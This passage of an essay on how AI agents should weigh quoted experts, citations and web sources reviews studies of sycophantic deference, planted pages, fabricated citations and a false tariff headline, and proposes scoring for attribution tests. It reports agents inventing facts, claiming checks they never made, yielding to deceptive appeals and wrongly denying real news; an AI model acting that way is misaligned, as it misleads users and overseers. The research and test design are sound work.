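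| Source's accuracy | If mistakes fall evenly on all wrong options | If half of them fall on the endorsed option |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 9 | 2 |
| 90% | 81 | 18 |

The second column of ratios may be more accurate, because people and models tend to choose the same tempting wrong answer. If it is, an endorsement from the 20% source is evidence against the option.

Information from a lookup tool was especially persuasive. In one condition the model called the tool itself, and in another the user reported what the tool had returned. The user's report moved most models nearly as much as the real tool result. The report should count for less because it can be mistaken or invented, while a model that calls a tool has direct evidence of where the answer came from. The difference may be small in an ordinary conversation, where users rarely have a reason to make up a lookup. It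 would be much larger on a web page that claims to quote an official database, and a model that trusts the quote as much as its own lookup has failed to check where the information came from.

In a study by Shapira and colleagues, models seem to have treated the user's opinion as evidence and given it too much weight. The researchers told the models in some trials that the user would see the answer and in others that only a private grader would. This made little difference to how much the models agreed with the user, although the usual explanation for such agreement is that training rewards models for pleasing people.

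Resisting bad endorsements can also mean rejecting good ones. In one comparison, Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time. Opus 5's rates were 21% and 27%. The suggestion was correct on half of the questions, those the model had first gotten wrong. Sonnet 5 must therefore have accepted at least 96% of the credible sources' wrong suggestions. Opus 5 would have looked excellent on a test that used only false endorsements, but it must have rejected at least 46% of the credible sources' corrections, even if it never followed a wrong suggestion.

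Instructions not to defer to the user had a similar drawback. Although they mentioned only the user, they also made the models less willing to accept answers from credible sources, and this effect was closely correlated with the drop in deference to the user.

### One habit or two

These results raise the question of whether a model's deference to users and its deference to sources depend on the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues looked for the weights that most supported giving in to users and set 1,000 of them to zero, out of several billion weights in total. On new questions of the same kind, Llama 3.1 8B then gave in 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, while its performance on unrelated tests hardly changed. It also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers searched separately for the weights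 that supported deference to sources, about a third were the same ones.

Kumar and Chopra reached an apparently opposite conclusion. When they removed the pattern of internal activity associated with a verified-source note in three open models, compliance with wrong notes fell by 64 to 78 points. Removing the pattern associated with a user's endorsement lowered compliance by at most 11 points.

The two findings can be reconciled. Kumar and Chopra's two patterns were nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.90 to 0.995, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. They suggest that most of each pattern reflects that somebody has endorsed an answer, and that the small remainder depends on who did. Partial overlap would also fit the shared third of the weights, though the two groups studied different models. Partial overlap means that a model trained to resist pressure from users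 may still be easily swayed by sources, so developers have to test for both.

### Government offices and repeated tables

The experiments so far set a label against what the model had already learned. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed that influence by using invented people, places and products. They showed 13 open models two tables that gave different values for one fact, such as a person's date of birth, and measured how naming a source for each table changed the probability of each answer. The sources were also invented, and included government offices, newspapers, private individuals and social media users.

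All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Eleven preferred government offices and newspapers to individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. An academic title made only a slight difference.

An agent can reasonably trust a civil registry over a random username for a date of birth, because registries make fewer mistakes about birth dates. But this is a mistake if the agent has no evidence that the registry published the page. Follower counts should get much less weight, since people can buy followers.

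Repetition reversed the models' preferences. When the researchers showed the same table twice under one social media user's name, all 13 models preferred it to the government's version, with an average shift of 30 points. When they showed it once and named two social media users as its sources, the average shift was only 6 points. The second source should have had more effect than the second copy, because another person may add evidence that repetition doesn't. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough.

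This conflicts with the results of Metales and colleagues and of SearchGEO, where repeats from a single source had little or no effect. The difference may come from the task. Schuster and colleagues mostly made the models choose between two answers they knew nothing about, so even a slight bias towards repeated text could decide the answer. They also tested models that are now old, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

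### Claims the model already doubts

A model that is nearly certain should hardly change its view, whoever is speaking. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, tested this with 12 health claims, some clearly false, some overstated and some reasonable but too absolute. Each model first rated a claim on a seven-point scale and wrote an argument against its own view. It then reread the argument, now attributed to sources ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, with evidence ranging from a small pilot study to a large randomized trial.

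The four models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.3-70B, Grok-3 and GPT-4o, generally moved least on the clearly false claims, as they should. Qi and Lerman's term for this, "immunity", is too strong to apply to all four. On their measure, which divides the shift in rating by the strength of the source and evidence, Llama moved more on clearly false claims (0.26) than Qwen did on overstated ones (0.17).

When the evidence was weak, models still shifted more if the source was more authoritative. This can be sensible, since the World Health Organization would probably be more careful than a Reddit user about which pilot studies it promotes. But the text was the model's own argument with a famous name attached, and anyone writing a web page can attach the same name to any argument.

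### Citations that turn models against true claims

Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, found that a made-up citation can make a model reject true claims as well as believe false ones. They attached real and fabricated citations to true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and compared how seven models answered with how they answered the same kinds of claims without a citation.

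Fabricated citations raised every model's error rate on true claims, by between 3 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22 for Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate rose from 32% to 47%, and GPT-5.4 mini's from 18% to 37%. Khurana and colleagues' figures contradict their claim that this was the worst condition for every model. Gemma 3 4B, for example, was wrong about 24% of true claims with fabricated citations and 42% of false claims with no citation.

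By the formula, a fake citation should barely change the agent's belief in the claim. A larger drop would make sense only if people invented citations mostly for false claims and the models recognized which citations were fake. The models don't seem to have recognized them, since real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models. For GPT-5.4 mini, the increase was 16 points with real citations and 20 with fabricated ones.

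For Llama, Claude and GPT-5.4 mini, fabricated citations instead reduced errors on false claims. These models apparently became more willing to reject any claim that came with a citation, whether it was true or false, so the reduction doesn't show that they can tell good citations from bad.

Citing an invented paper had about the same effect whether the citation named a minor journal or *Nature*. This is surprising, given how strongly the models in Mammen and colleagues' experiment responded to rank. Perhaps models can use a plain statement that a physician prefers answer B more easily than a journal's name in the middle of a sentence.

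Some of the measured errors may have been fair objections to the citations. Half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, and the "real" citations for general knowledge came from other subjects. A model could reasonably point out that a paper on heart disease doesn't support a claim about a film. The small AI model that judged the answers may sometimes have mistaken such an objection for a denial of the claim.

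An agent's answers should distinguish between whether a source is reliable and whether its claim is true. Suppose a page cites a paper for a film's release year, and the agent finds that the paper doesn't exist. The agent has learned that the page's writer is unreliable and that this citation gives no support. The year may still be correct, and the agent can check it elsewhere.

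## Deciding whether to repeat, qualify or act on a statement

How sure an agent needs to be depends on what the user wants. Take the claim that a dam is leaking, posted on an account in the name of the hydrologist Ines Lindqvist. A user might ask what Lindqvist said about the dam, ask whether the dam is leaking, or ask for help doing something about it.

To report what Lindqvist said, the agent has to establish who wrote the post and whether it has the full wording and context. It doesn't need to know anything about the dam. To say whether the dam is leaking, it has to weigh all the evidence, and the post is only one piece. An inspection report could settle that question even if nobody found out who ran the account. Before acting, the agent also needs to know what the user could gain or lose and whether the user has authorized the action.

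An agent can easily report an attribution as if it were a finding. It makes this mistake if a user asks whether a dam is leaking and it replies "Yes, according to Ines Lindqvist" when it has only seen an unverified account attribute that claim to her.

### Wording for each degree of confirmation

One or two sentences are usually enough to tell the user how far the agent got:

| Status | What the agent found | Model wording |
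|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Lindqvist's university page links to the account | "Ines Lindqvist wrote on Tuesday that the dam is leaking. I found no inspection report that supports or contradicts her." |
| Unconfirmed | Nothing that ties the account to her or rules her out | "An account in Ines Lindqvist's name posted on Tuesday that the dam is leaking, but I couldn't confirm that the account is hers." |
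| Refuted | Her university has announced that an impostor runs the account | "Ines Lindqvist did not write the post about a leak. Her university says it came from an impostor. I don't know whether the dam is leaking." |

The wording for the unconfirmed post describes only what the agent saw, so it is accurate no matter who runs the account. An ordinary failed search is not enough to call a statement "refuted"; the agent needs stronger evidence, such as a credible denial or a complete recording.

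If the person said something similar, as Lindqvist did in the Oslo talk, the agent should give the real words.

The choice of verb can also imply that a statement is true. "Lindqvist revealed that the dam is leaking" or "pointed out that the dam is leaking" implies that she is right, while "said" leaves that open.

### Harm to the person named

A false attribution can harm someone outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives an example of this kind of error that its models might make, in which inaccurate, damaging information about a person spreads on social media.

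Someone who is falsely quoted may never find out. A Google alert led Robert Kelchen to a fake quotation attributed to him, and Emily Bender got one removed by writing to an editor. Neither could have done this if a chatbot had given the quotation to a thousand users in private conversations.

Repeating a statement is itself an action that can do harm, so a damaging quotation needs better evidence than a harmless one. If a user asks about an ugly remark they have already seen, the agent should tell them what it found. If nobody has asked, the agent should usually leave out a remark it can't confirm. Calling a genuine remark fake also does harm, because it can make an honest witness look like a liar or let a public figure avoid a fair question.

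### When the evidence is good enough to act

Suppose a shopkeeper below the dam expects a delivery tomorrow and has allowed the agent to cancel it. If the dam is leaking, canceling leaves the shopkeeper €100 better off than doing nothing. If the dam is sound, canceling costs €400 in fees and lost sales. Call the gain *G*, the loss *L* and the probability of a leak *p*. The average result of canceling is

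*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero only if *pG* is greater than *L* − *pL*. Adding *pL* to both sides and dividing by *L* + *G* gives the threshold for acting:

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

Canceling the delivery is worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is above 400 / 500, or 80%. The unconfirmed post raised that chance to only 38%, so canceling would lose €210 on average. If the account were confirmed, the chance would be 70%, and canceling would still lose €50 on average.

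The threshold can also be very low. If the user sleeps directly below the dam, a night elsewhere might cost €100, while avoiding a flood might be worth €50,000 or more. The threshold is then about 0.2%, far below the 20% chance already assigned to a leak before anyone saw the post, so an agent that withheld every unconfirmed statement would fail this user badly.

The formula is based on average outcomes, so someone who can't afford to lose €400 may reasonably want more certainty. The probabilities are also rough, so the agent shouldn't treat the calculation as decisive if the estimate is close to the threshold.

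### When one more check is worth its cost

A check is worthwhile only if at least one possible result would change the agent's decision. Checking Lindqvist's account wouldn't help the agent decide about the delivery. Even the strongest confirmation would put the chance of a leak at only 70%, below the threshold for stopping the delivery, so the agent would let it go ahead either way.

An engineer's inspection could do that. Suppose the engineer detects 90% of leaks and raises a false alarm at 5% of sound dams. If the chance of a leak is 38%, the chance of a correct alarm is about 34% and the chance of a false one is about 3%. If the agent cancels only after an alarm, the average result is 0.34 × €100 − 0.03 × €400, or €22, so the inspection is worth up to €22. Before the post, when the chance of a leak was 20%, it would have been worth only €2. The unconfirmed post is therefore a decent reason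 to have the dam inspected, though a poor one for cancelling the delivery.

A web search takes very little effort by comparison, so an agent should rarely skip one that could change its decision. The main exception is when waiting would do significant harm.

Steps the user can undo should come first because they make *L* smaller. If the supplier will hold the delivery for a day for €20, and holding it would still save €100 if there is a leak, the threshold drops to 20 / 120, or 17%. The unconfirmed post is then enough to justify the delay, which leaves time for an inspection. Similarly, before installing an unfamiliar add-on, such as one of the fabricated skills in the OpenClaw test, an agent could try it on a disposable machine with no access to the user's accounts.

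The agent should also ask the user before taking any costly step. The shopkeeper knows much better than the agent what a missed delivery would cost, and may know someone who works at the dam. But OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm every trivial action may get used to approving everything.

### The tariff pause that Kevin Hassett didn't announce

By 7 April 2025, stock markets had been falling for days because of new US tariffs. That morning, a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether President Trump would consider pausing them for 90 days. Hassett replied that "the president is going to decide what the president is going to decide", according to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025). Within two hours, CNBC and Reuters reported that Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause for every country except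 China.

Most of the times below come from CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025). The times 10:09, 10:14 and 10:33 come from Czopek's PolitiFact fact-check, *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause* (2025).

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:30 | Hassett gives his answer on Fox News |
| 10:09 | Stock prices start to climb |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an anonymous X account with about 1,000 followers, posts the false headline |
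| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous account with more than 800,000 followers, copies it |
| 10:14 | ForexLive, a market news site, warns that the source is unclear |
| 10:15 | CNBC's presenters read the headline on air, and a banner soon follows |
| 10:19 | Reuters publishes it, citing CNBC |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House press secretary has called it "fake news" |
| 12:28 | Reuters issues a notice withdrawing its report |

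NPR reported that the stock market's value swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18. Prices fell again after the denial. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) described an 8% swing in about half an hour, although the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, ended the day 0.2% lower.

Nobody has established where the false headline about a 90-day tariff pause came from. Prices began to rise two minutes before the first known post, and Hammer Capital said it was repeating what trading desks were already sending around. Early coverage could mislead an agent about the order of events. For example, Roberts (2025), in *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*, traced the headline to Walter Bloomberg's post, which was a copy, and said the denial came an hour later.

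Czopek reports that the people behind the Walter Bloomberg account told The Wall Street Journal they had seen the headline on another account and judged it credible because the market was moving. But the rise in prices was hardly independent confirmation, because traders who believed the rumor would have pushed prices up whether or not it was true.

One CNBC presenter qualified the claim with "apparently", and another said they were still trying to find the source. But the network's banner stated the claim as fact because an employee wrongly believed that somebody had confirmed it, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. Reuters then cited CNBC, so the presenters' doubts did not stop the error from spreading.

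An agent that saw the headline at 10:19 could have looked for the interview, which had aired almost two hours earlier. If it found a recording, a good answer would have been, "Asked about a 90-day pause, Hassett said only that the president would decide. I found no recording in which he says Trump is considering one." If it found none, it should have called the remark unconfirmed.

Hassett hadn't said what the headline claimed, but an agent that told users on 7 April that there would be no pause would still have been wrong. On 9 April, Trump announced a 90-day delay for some tariffs on every country except China, much as the headline had suggested.

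Buying stocks on the headline was a poor bet by the time it reached Reuters. Suppose a real pause would lift prices by 9 points in total and they had already risen by 7. A buyer would then gain 2 points if the report was true and lose about 7 if it was false, so buying made sense only if the report was more than about 78% likely to be true. A buyer who waited 14 minutes would have seen the White House's denial.

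### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's rule is that models should not follow instructions on web pages unless a user or developer tells them to. Even then, when it is unclear where an instruction came from, the model should ask before doing anything with serious consequences. For example, if a user asks the model to follow a company wiki page that tells staff to turn off two-factor authentication, the model should still check, because someone may have tampered with the page. Models should also keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones.

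That text dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the same approach to side effects and explains that the Spec is partly a target, which the company's models do not yet fully meet.

As with the airline refund offer, these rules don't fully cover a page that supplies only a factual claim. If a user has told an agent to buy stocks when Hassett announces a tariff pause, a false headline is enough to trigger the purchase. The rule on side effects is a reason for the agent to be careful and perhaps to ask, but it doesn't specify how probable the announcement must be before the agent buys.

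In context, OpenAI's statement that "a random web page should not be trusted at all" is about whether to follow a page's instructions, not whether to believe its factual claims.

*System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (1 September 2026), Anthropic's published standing instructions for its chat apps, tells Claude to say when it can't verify a name, figure or fact it states, and to admit it doesn't know when it has no real basis for an answer. It also tells Claude not to infer a user's name from a handle, since supplying a name amounts to a claim about who someone is. An agent could apply the same reasoning to the handle of an account that seems to belong to an expert.

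The prompt doesn't define what counts as verifying a fact, so an agent that found the Bezos quotation in ThePrint on 19 June might have thought it had verified the quotation. Under another rule, Claude should avoid persuasive writing that attributes fictional quotes to real public figures, but that rule doesn't cover fake quotes that Claude finds on the web and believes.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that these published instructions also apply only to Anthropic's chat apps, not to Claude Code or Claude Cowork, the company's tools for longer tasks. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a broader account of how Claude should behave, relies more on the model's overall judgment than on fixed rules. That seems sensible for unforeseen cases, but outsiders will find it harder to predict when Claude will act on an unconfirmed statement.

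### Whether caveats make answers useless

An agent that attaches a doubt to every sentence is tiresome to read, and users will soon skip its warnings. This is a valid objection to general warnings such as "Online information may be inaccurate", which is true of every web page and so gives the user no reason to treat one statement differently from another.

OpenAI's rule of thumb is to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. If an unconfirmed account in a mathematician's name corrects a typo, the correction needs no caveat, but an investment tip from the same account does. OpenAI also ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, so hedging an attribution that the agent has confirmed makes the answer worse. Anthropic asks Claude to keep caveats brief and spend most of the answer on the main point.

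Vague corrections often fail. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models on false statements, presented as something a student was studying or a professor wanted papers on. The models objected in 65.3% of their answers, but usually indirectly, such as by calling a false statement an oversimplification. They objected less often when the user credited the statement to a textbook than when the user credited it to a friend. The answers averaged about 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained any objection.

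The researchers then had 300 people rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's answer. Among English and German speakers, only answers that explicitly called the statement wrong reliably moved ratings in the right direction. Even after these answers, only 46.7% of the English speakers' ratings and 43.8% of the German speakers' ratings marked the statement as inaccurate. After indirect objections, the figures were 28.7% and 28.6%. But among Chinese speakers, ratings changed significantly only after answers that first affirmed the statement and then objected indirectly.

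The participants were looking for search terms, not judging quotations, so the percentages may not apply to attributions. But the result supports writing "Bezos did not say this" rather than "some have questioned this quotation", at least in English and German. Putting that sentence near the top of the answer also seems wise, although the study didn't test this.

Adding a caveat is also a poor substitute for having the agent check the statement. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message, from conversations up to October 2025. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in only 28.7% of the 368,644 pairs where they were replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Uncertain wording made little difference. When an answer contained it, users were 10% more likely to ask for support and 4% more likely to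 dispute the answer, relative to accepting it. Some users may have checked elsewhere without mentioning it.

The answers also gave users little to check. In the same pairs, 31.9% of answers appealed to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, since about a third of the appeals in a small sample were false matches and the saved conversations may have lost some links. After correcting for the false matches, Biswas and Lin still estimate that roughly 16 answers appealed to an authority for every one that contained a web address. For the post about the dam, an agent can avoid this problem by linking to the post and to the university page where it looked for the account.

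## Measuring source checking separately from general distrust

After a developer tries to improve an agent's source checking, the agent may accept fewer fake attributions because it checks sources better or because it rejects more attributions of every kind. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, resisted all of SearchGEO's planted pages but also denied that a real AI assistant was a legitimate option. A useful test therefore needs to include both genuine and fake attributions and score them together.

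### Discrimination and response bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people notice faint signals, provides a score that separates source checking from general distrust. It starts from two rates, the share of genuine attributions that a model accepts (*H*) and the share of fake ones it accepts (*F*).

The theory assumes that a model has some amount of evidence for each attribution and accepts those above a threshold. The evidence is stronger on average for genuine attributions than for fakes, and in each group it follows a bell curve of the same width. Two quantities then determine how often the model accepts genuine attributions and how often it accepts fakes. Discrimination (d′) is the distance between the two averages. Response bias (c) is how far the threshold lies above or below their midpoint.

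To calculate them, the tester converts each rate to standard normal units with a function called z. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Under the theory's assumptions, z(*H*) equals d′/2 − c and z(*F*) equals −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c, so

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ × (z(*H*) + z(*F*))

A d′ of zero means the model can't distinguish genuine attributions from fakes at all. A positive c means it leans towards rejecting attributions, and a negative c means it leans towards accepting them.

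Suppose model A is an agent before any changes, and B and C are two attempts to improve it:

| Model | Genuine accepted | Fake accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| B | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | +0.51 |
| C | 88% | 10% | 2.46 | +0.05 |

For A, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.40) is −0.25. Their difference is 1.53, and the negative of half their sum is −0.51. For B, the two values are 0.25 and −1.28, so the difference is also 1.53.

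B and C both accept 10% of fake attributions, down from 40% for A. But B is only more suspicious than A, so it also rejects 40% of genuine attributions. C is better at telling genuine attributions from fake ones, and it rejects only slightly more genuine ones than A does.

A model that rejects every attribution has an acceptance rate of zero for both genuine and fake ones, and z is infinite at zero. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of items in each group. With 100 genuine and 100 fake attributions, the model then gets a d′ of 0 and a c of +2.58.

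The gap in d′ between A and C is almost three times its standard error with 100 attributions of each kind, but only about one and a half times with 25 of each, so chance could explain the gap in the smaller test.

### How suspicious a model should be

A lean in either direction isn't necessarily a fault. Suppose that an agent meets 1,000 attributions and only 50 of them are fake:

| Model | Fakes accepted | Genuine rejected | Total errors |
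|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 95 | 115 |
| B | 5 | 380 | 385 |
| C | 5 | 114 | 119 |

B would look four times as good as A on a test that used only fakes, but it makes more than three times as many errors here. C discriminates better than A but makes slightly more errors, because A accepts attributions more readily, which helps when most of them are genuine. With its own discrimination and A's bias, C would make only about 51 errors.

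Nobody knows what share of expert attributions are fake, and accepting a fake one and rejecting a real one aren't equally harmful. Developers can fairly easily adjust a model's threshold for rejecting attributions to suit the task, but this doesn't help a model that can't tell real attributions from fake ones. They should therefore report d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes the two, separately from c, which measures its overall tendency to accept or reject attributions.

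### Audits that contain only false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly tests leading chatbots on claims it has found to be false. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes three kinds of prompt: neutral questions, questions that assume the claim is true, and attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The tests include no true claims, so they measure something like *F* but not *H*.

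NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) covers the month before:

| Audit | Repeated the falsehood | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) puts the rate of repeated falsehoods at just over 28% but gives no public figure for non-answers. The public summary of the next audit, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), gives neither rate.

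Between August 2024 and August 2025, the rate at which the chatbots repeated falsehoods nearly doubled, but they also debunked more claims. If non-answers count as failures, as they did in NewsGuard's earlier reports, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35% by NewsGuard's count. NewsGuard's explanation is that chatbots with web search stopped declining to answer and began to draw on unreliable pages.

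The chatbots may have become worse at recognizing falsehoods, or they may have become more likely to accept claims of every kind. If they had accepted 60% of comparable true claims in 2024 and 78% in 2025, their d′ would have been about 1.2 in both years, and only their bias would have changed. NewsGuard could distinguish between these explanations by also testing true claims that sound equally surprising.

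The audits are also small. The Decoder reports August 2025 rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini, which would be three and five answers out of 30, and a difference of two answers could easily be due to chance.

A chatbot could have passed either of two tests from August 2026 by denying everything. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint test with NewsGuard, chatbots failed less often than search engines on 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The comparison is rough, because a search engine failed only if the relevant links on its first page gave only false information. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, got misinformation about fake content from several models, in some cases after it had published a correction.

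### Real news that chatbots rejected

Early on 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela and announced that it had captured President Nicolás Maduro. Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) reported this for the Associated Press by 8:35 that morning, New York time. Shortly before nine, Wired asked several chatbots why it had happened.

Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* (2026) reports that when ChatGPT was asked about these events, it replied, "That didn't happen." Claude also began by saying that it had no information about them, but it then searched and gave a summary with links to news reports. Perplexity, an AI search service, answered that no credible reporting supported the question and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation. In an audit of only false claims, answers like those from ChatGPT and Perplexity would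 have counted as exemplary debunks.

ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2024, but that doesn't fully explain the error. When the Tow Center asked the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) attributes the error to the automatic decision about whether to search. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing power on the answer. A suspicious question is a good reason to check more.

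ChatGPT's reasons for its denial would sound sensible in another context. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* quotes ChatGPT's suggestion that the confusion came from sensational headlines and "social media misinformation". A user who knew nothing about the attack might have taken this for careful fact-checking.

Something similar happened in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. The model denied that the year was 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). Its training data ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accused Karpathy of trickery, then apologized once it could look up the date. Several news sites covered the episode, but their reports seem to rest on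 Karpathy's own account, so they count as one source.

These are single conversations with models that companies have since replaced, and they don't show how often chatbots reject real news. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes one larger test of real news, which found "acute fragility under imperfect prompts" when six commercial chatbots answered questions about emerging news. But a tester couldn't combine its results with NewsGuard's to calculate d′, because the true and false claims have to be equally difficult.

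### One statement on four pages

A test of attributions can achieve this by using the same statement as both a genuine and a fake one. Suppose the statement is Ines Lindqvist's warning about the dam. The tester puts it on four kinds of page:

| Page | Did she say it? | Shortcut that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Her own account | Yes | Rejecting all social media posts |
| A clone account | No | Trusting a name, photo and biography |
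| A mirror of her account | Yes | Rejecting every unofficial page |
| A satire page | No | Reading only the post and not the profile |

Each version needs its own small copy of the web. The expert's real account contains the statement in the mirror version but not in the clone and satire versions. Her university page links to the real account in all four versions, so an agent that makes the right checks can always find the answer.

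Half of the genuine attributions and half of the fake ones should contain true statements, and the rest should contain false ones. Otherwise, a model could score well by judging only whether the dam is leaking. With this balance, a model that accepts every true claim and rejects every false one accepts half of each group, so its d′ is zero.

The experts should include obscure people as well as famous ones, since a model may recognize a famous name and distrust an unfamiliar one. With 25 experts of each kind, one true and one false statement per expert, and four pages per statement, the test has 400 items. Each kind of expert then has 100 genuine and 100 fake attributions, which is enough to calculate d′ and c separately for the two groups. The model should see each version of a statement in a fresh session so that it can't compare them. Because four items share each statement, the tester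 should treat each expert as one unit when estimating the margin of error.

A few extra items should leave it unclear whether the expert made the statement, for example by making the university page fail to load. The best answer to these is that the attribution is unconfirmed. They need a separate score because d′ requires items whose correct answer is yes or no.

### Scoring the probability, the checks and the wording

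The tester can ask the model for the probability that the expert made the statement and, separately, the probability that the statement is true. The two answers would show when a false citation makes a model less likely to accept a true claim, as happened with several models in Khurana and colleagues' experiment.

A common penalty for a probability estimate is the square of its distance from the right answer, which is 1 for a genuine attribution and 0 for a fake one. A model that gives a fake attribution a 90% chance of being genuine gets a penalty of 0.81, while one that gives it 60% gets 0.36. Always answering 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 on every item, so a useful model should average less than that.

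The probabilities are also useful if the theory's bell-shaped curves turn out to be wrong. The tester can repeatedly pick one genuine and one fake attribution at random and count how often a model gives the genuine one a higher probability. This measure doesn't depend on any threshold. If the curves are right, it would be 86% for models A and B and 96% for C.

A log of the pages the agent opened shows whether it made the checks. The agent's own description of its checks is not enough, because the agent may claim to have read a page it never opened.

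The final wording needs a separate score because it is what the user sees. A model might estimate a 55% chance that an attribution is genuine but still write "Lindqvist warned that the dam is leaking." Another might write "I couldn't confirm this" under every attribution. If the evidence was available, that answer should count as failing to accept a genuine statement or expose a fake one, although it is less harmful than a confident error.

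### Eight agents as moderators

*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that scores an agent's checks and decisions separately. In its 750 tasks, the agent reviews Wikipedia edits, online shop refunds or Reddit posts. The first page often suggests the wrong decision, and the deciding evidence is on other pages. The researchers ran eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 115 of the tasks.

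In some tasks the warning is a false alarm, so an agent that treats every warning as proof would fail them. In a Reddit example, a spam filter flags a developer who has posted about the same software in three forums. The developer's history shows that the posts were weeks apart, had different content and described a free tool, so the agent should approve them.

On Wikipedia, the agents scored 73.6% on false alarms, where the edits were sound, but only 10.2% on coordinated editing, where three accounts push an article in the same direction within a short time. They rarely opened any of the required pages beyond the one they started on, so they must have approved most of the sound edits without checking them. A tester who saw only the decisions might wrongly conclude that the agents had investigated the false alarms well. Each category had only seven tasks, so both scores are rough.

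Agents that opened the right pages did not always make the right decisions. In Reddit tasks that required checking a post against its original source, the agents visited 75.0% of the required pages but scored 40.4% on decisions. Hints about where to look increased the share of pages visited on Wikipedia by 3.2 percentage points but left the average decision score unchanged.

Sakib and colleagues also found made-up facts in 12.6% of runs, including details from pages the agents had never opened. The researchers detected these with automatic text matching, which may have flagged some harmless rewording.

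The scoring makes the results hard to interpret in terms of d′ and c. An agent gets 80% of the credit for some cautious alternatives, such as passing a suspicious order to a human instead of refusing it. This is reasonable for a moderator, but it also rewards general caution. On Wikipedia, 27.4 points of one Qwen-3 model's score came from such alternatives. Approval is the right answer in only three of the 50 shop tasks that the researchers describe in most detail. They included those three so that agents couldn't succeed by always refusing, but an agent that never approved anything would lose at most 6 points.

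In a second experiment, the researchers sent the agents an appeal after their decision. When the decision was right, the appeal was deceptive, and GPT gave in 60% of the time and Gemini 52%. When the decision was wrong, the appeal contained valid evidence, but only one of the four models tested ever fully corrected itself, in 11.1% of cases. Some of the others acknowledged the evidence but failed to reverse their decisions. The wrong decisions probably came from harder tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Still, making these agents generally more suspicious or more trusting would have worsened their response to one of the two kinds of appeal.

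### Websites the model has never heard of

A model can also distrust a source just because the source is unfamiliar. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, compared models' ratings of websites with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news sources. Llama 3.3 gave one site a low rating, mainly because it had no information about the site's reputation. Media Bias/Fact Check's rating was also low, so an ordinary accuracy score would count this as a success. The researchers rightly call it unreliable, because the same reasoning would give every good new site a low rating.

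Gemma 3 made the opposite mistake with the same site. It invented a charity with a public list of board members and good reviews, and rated the site medium.

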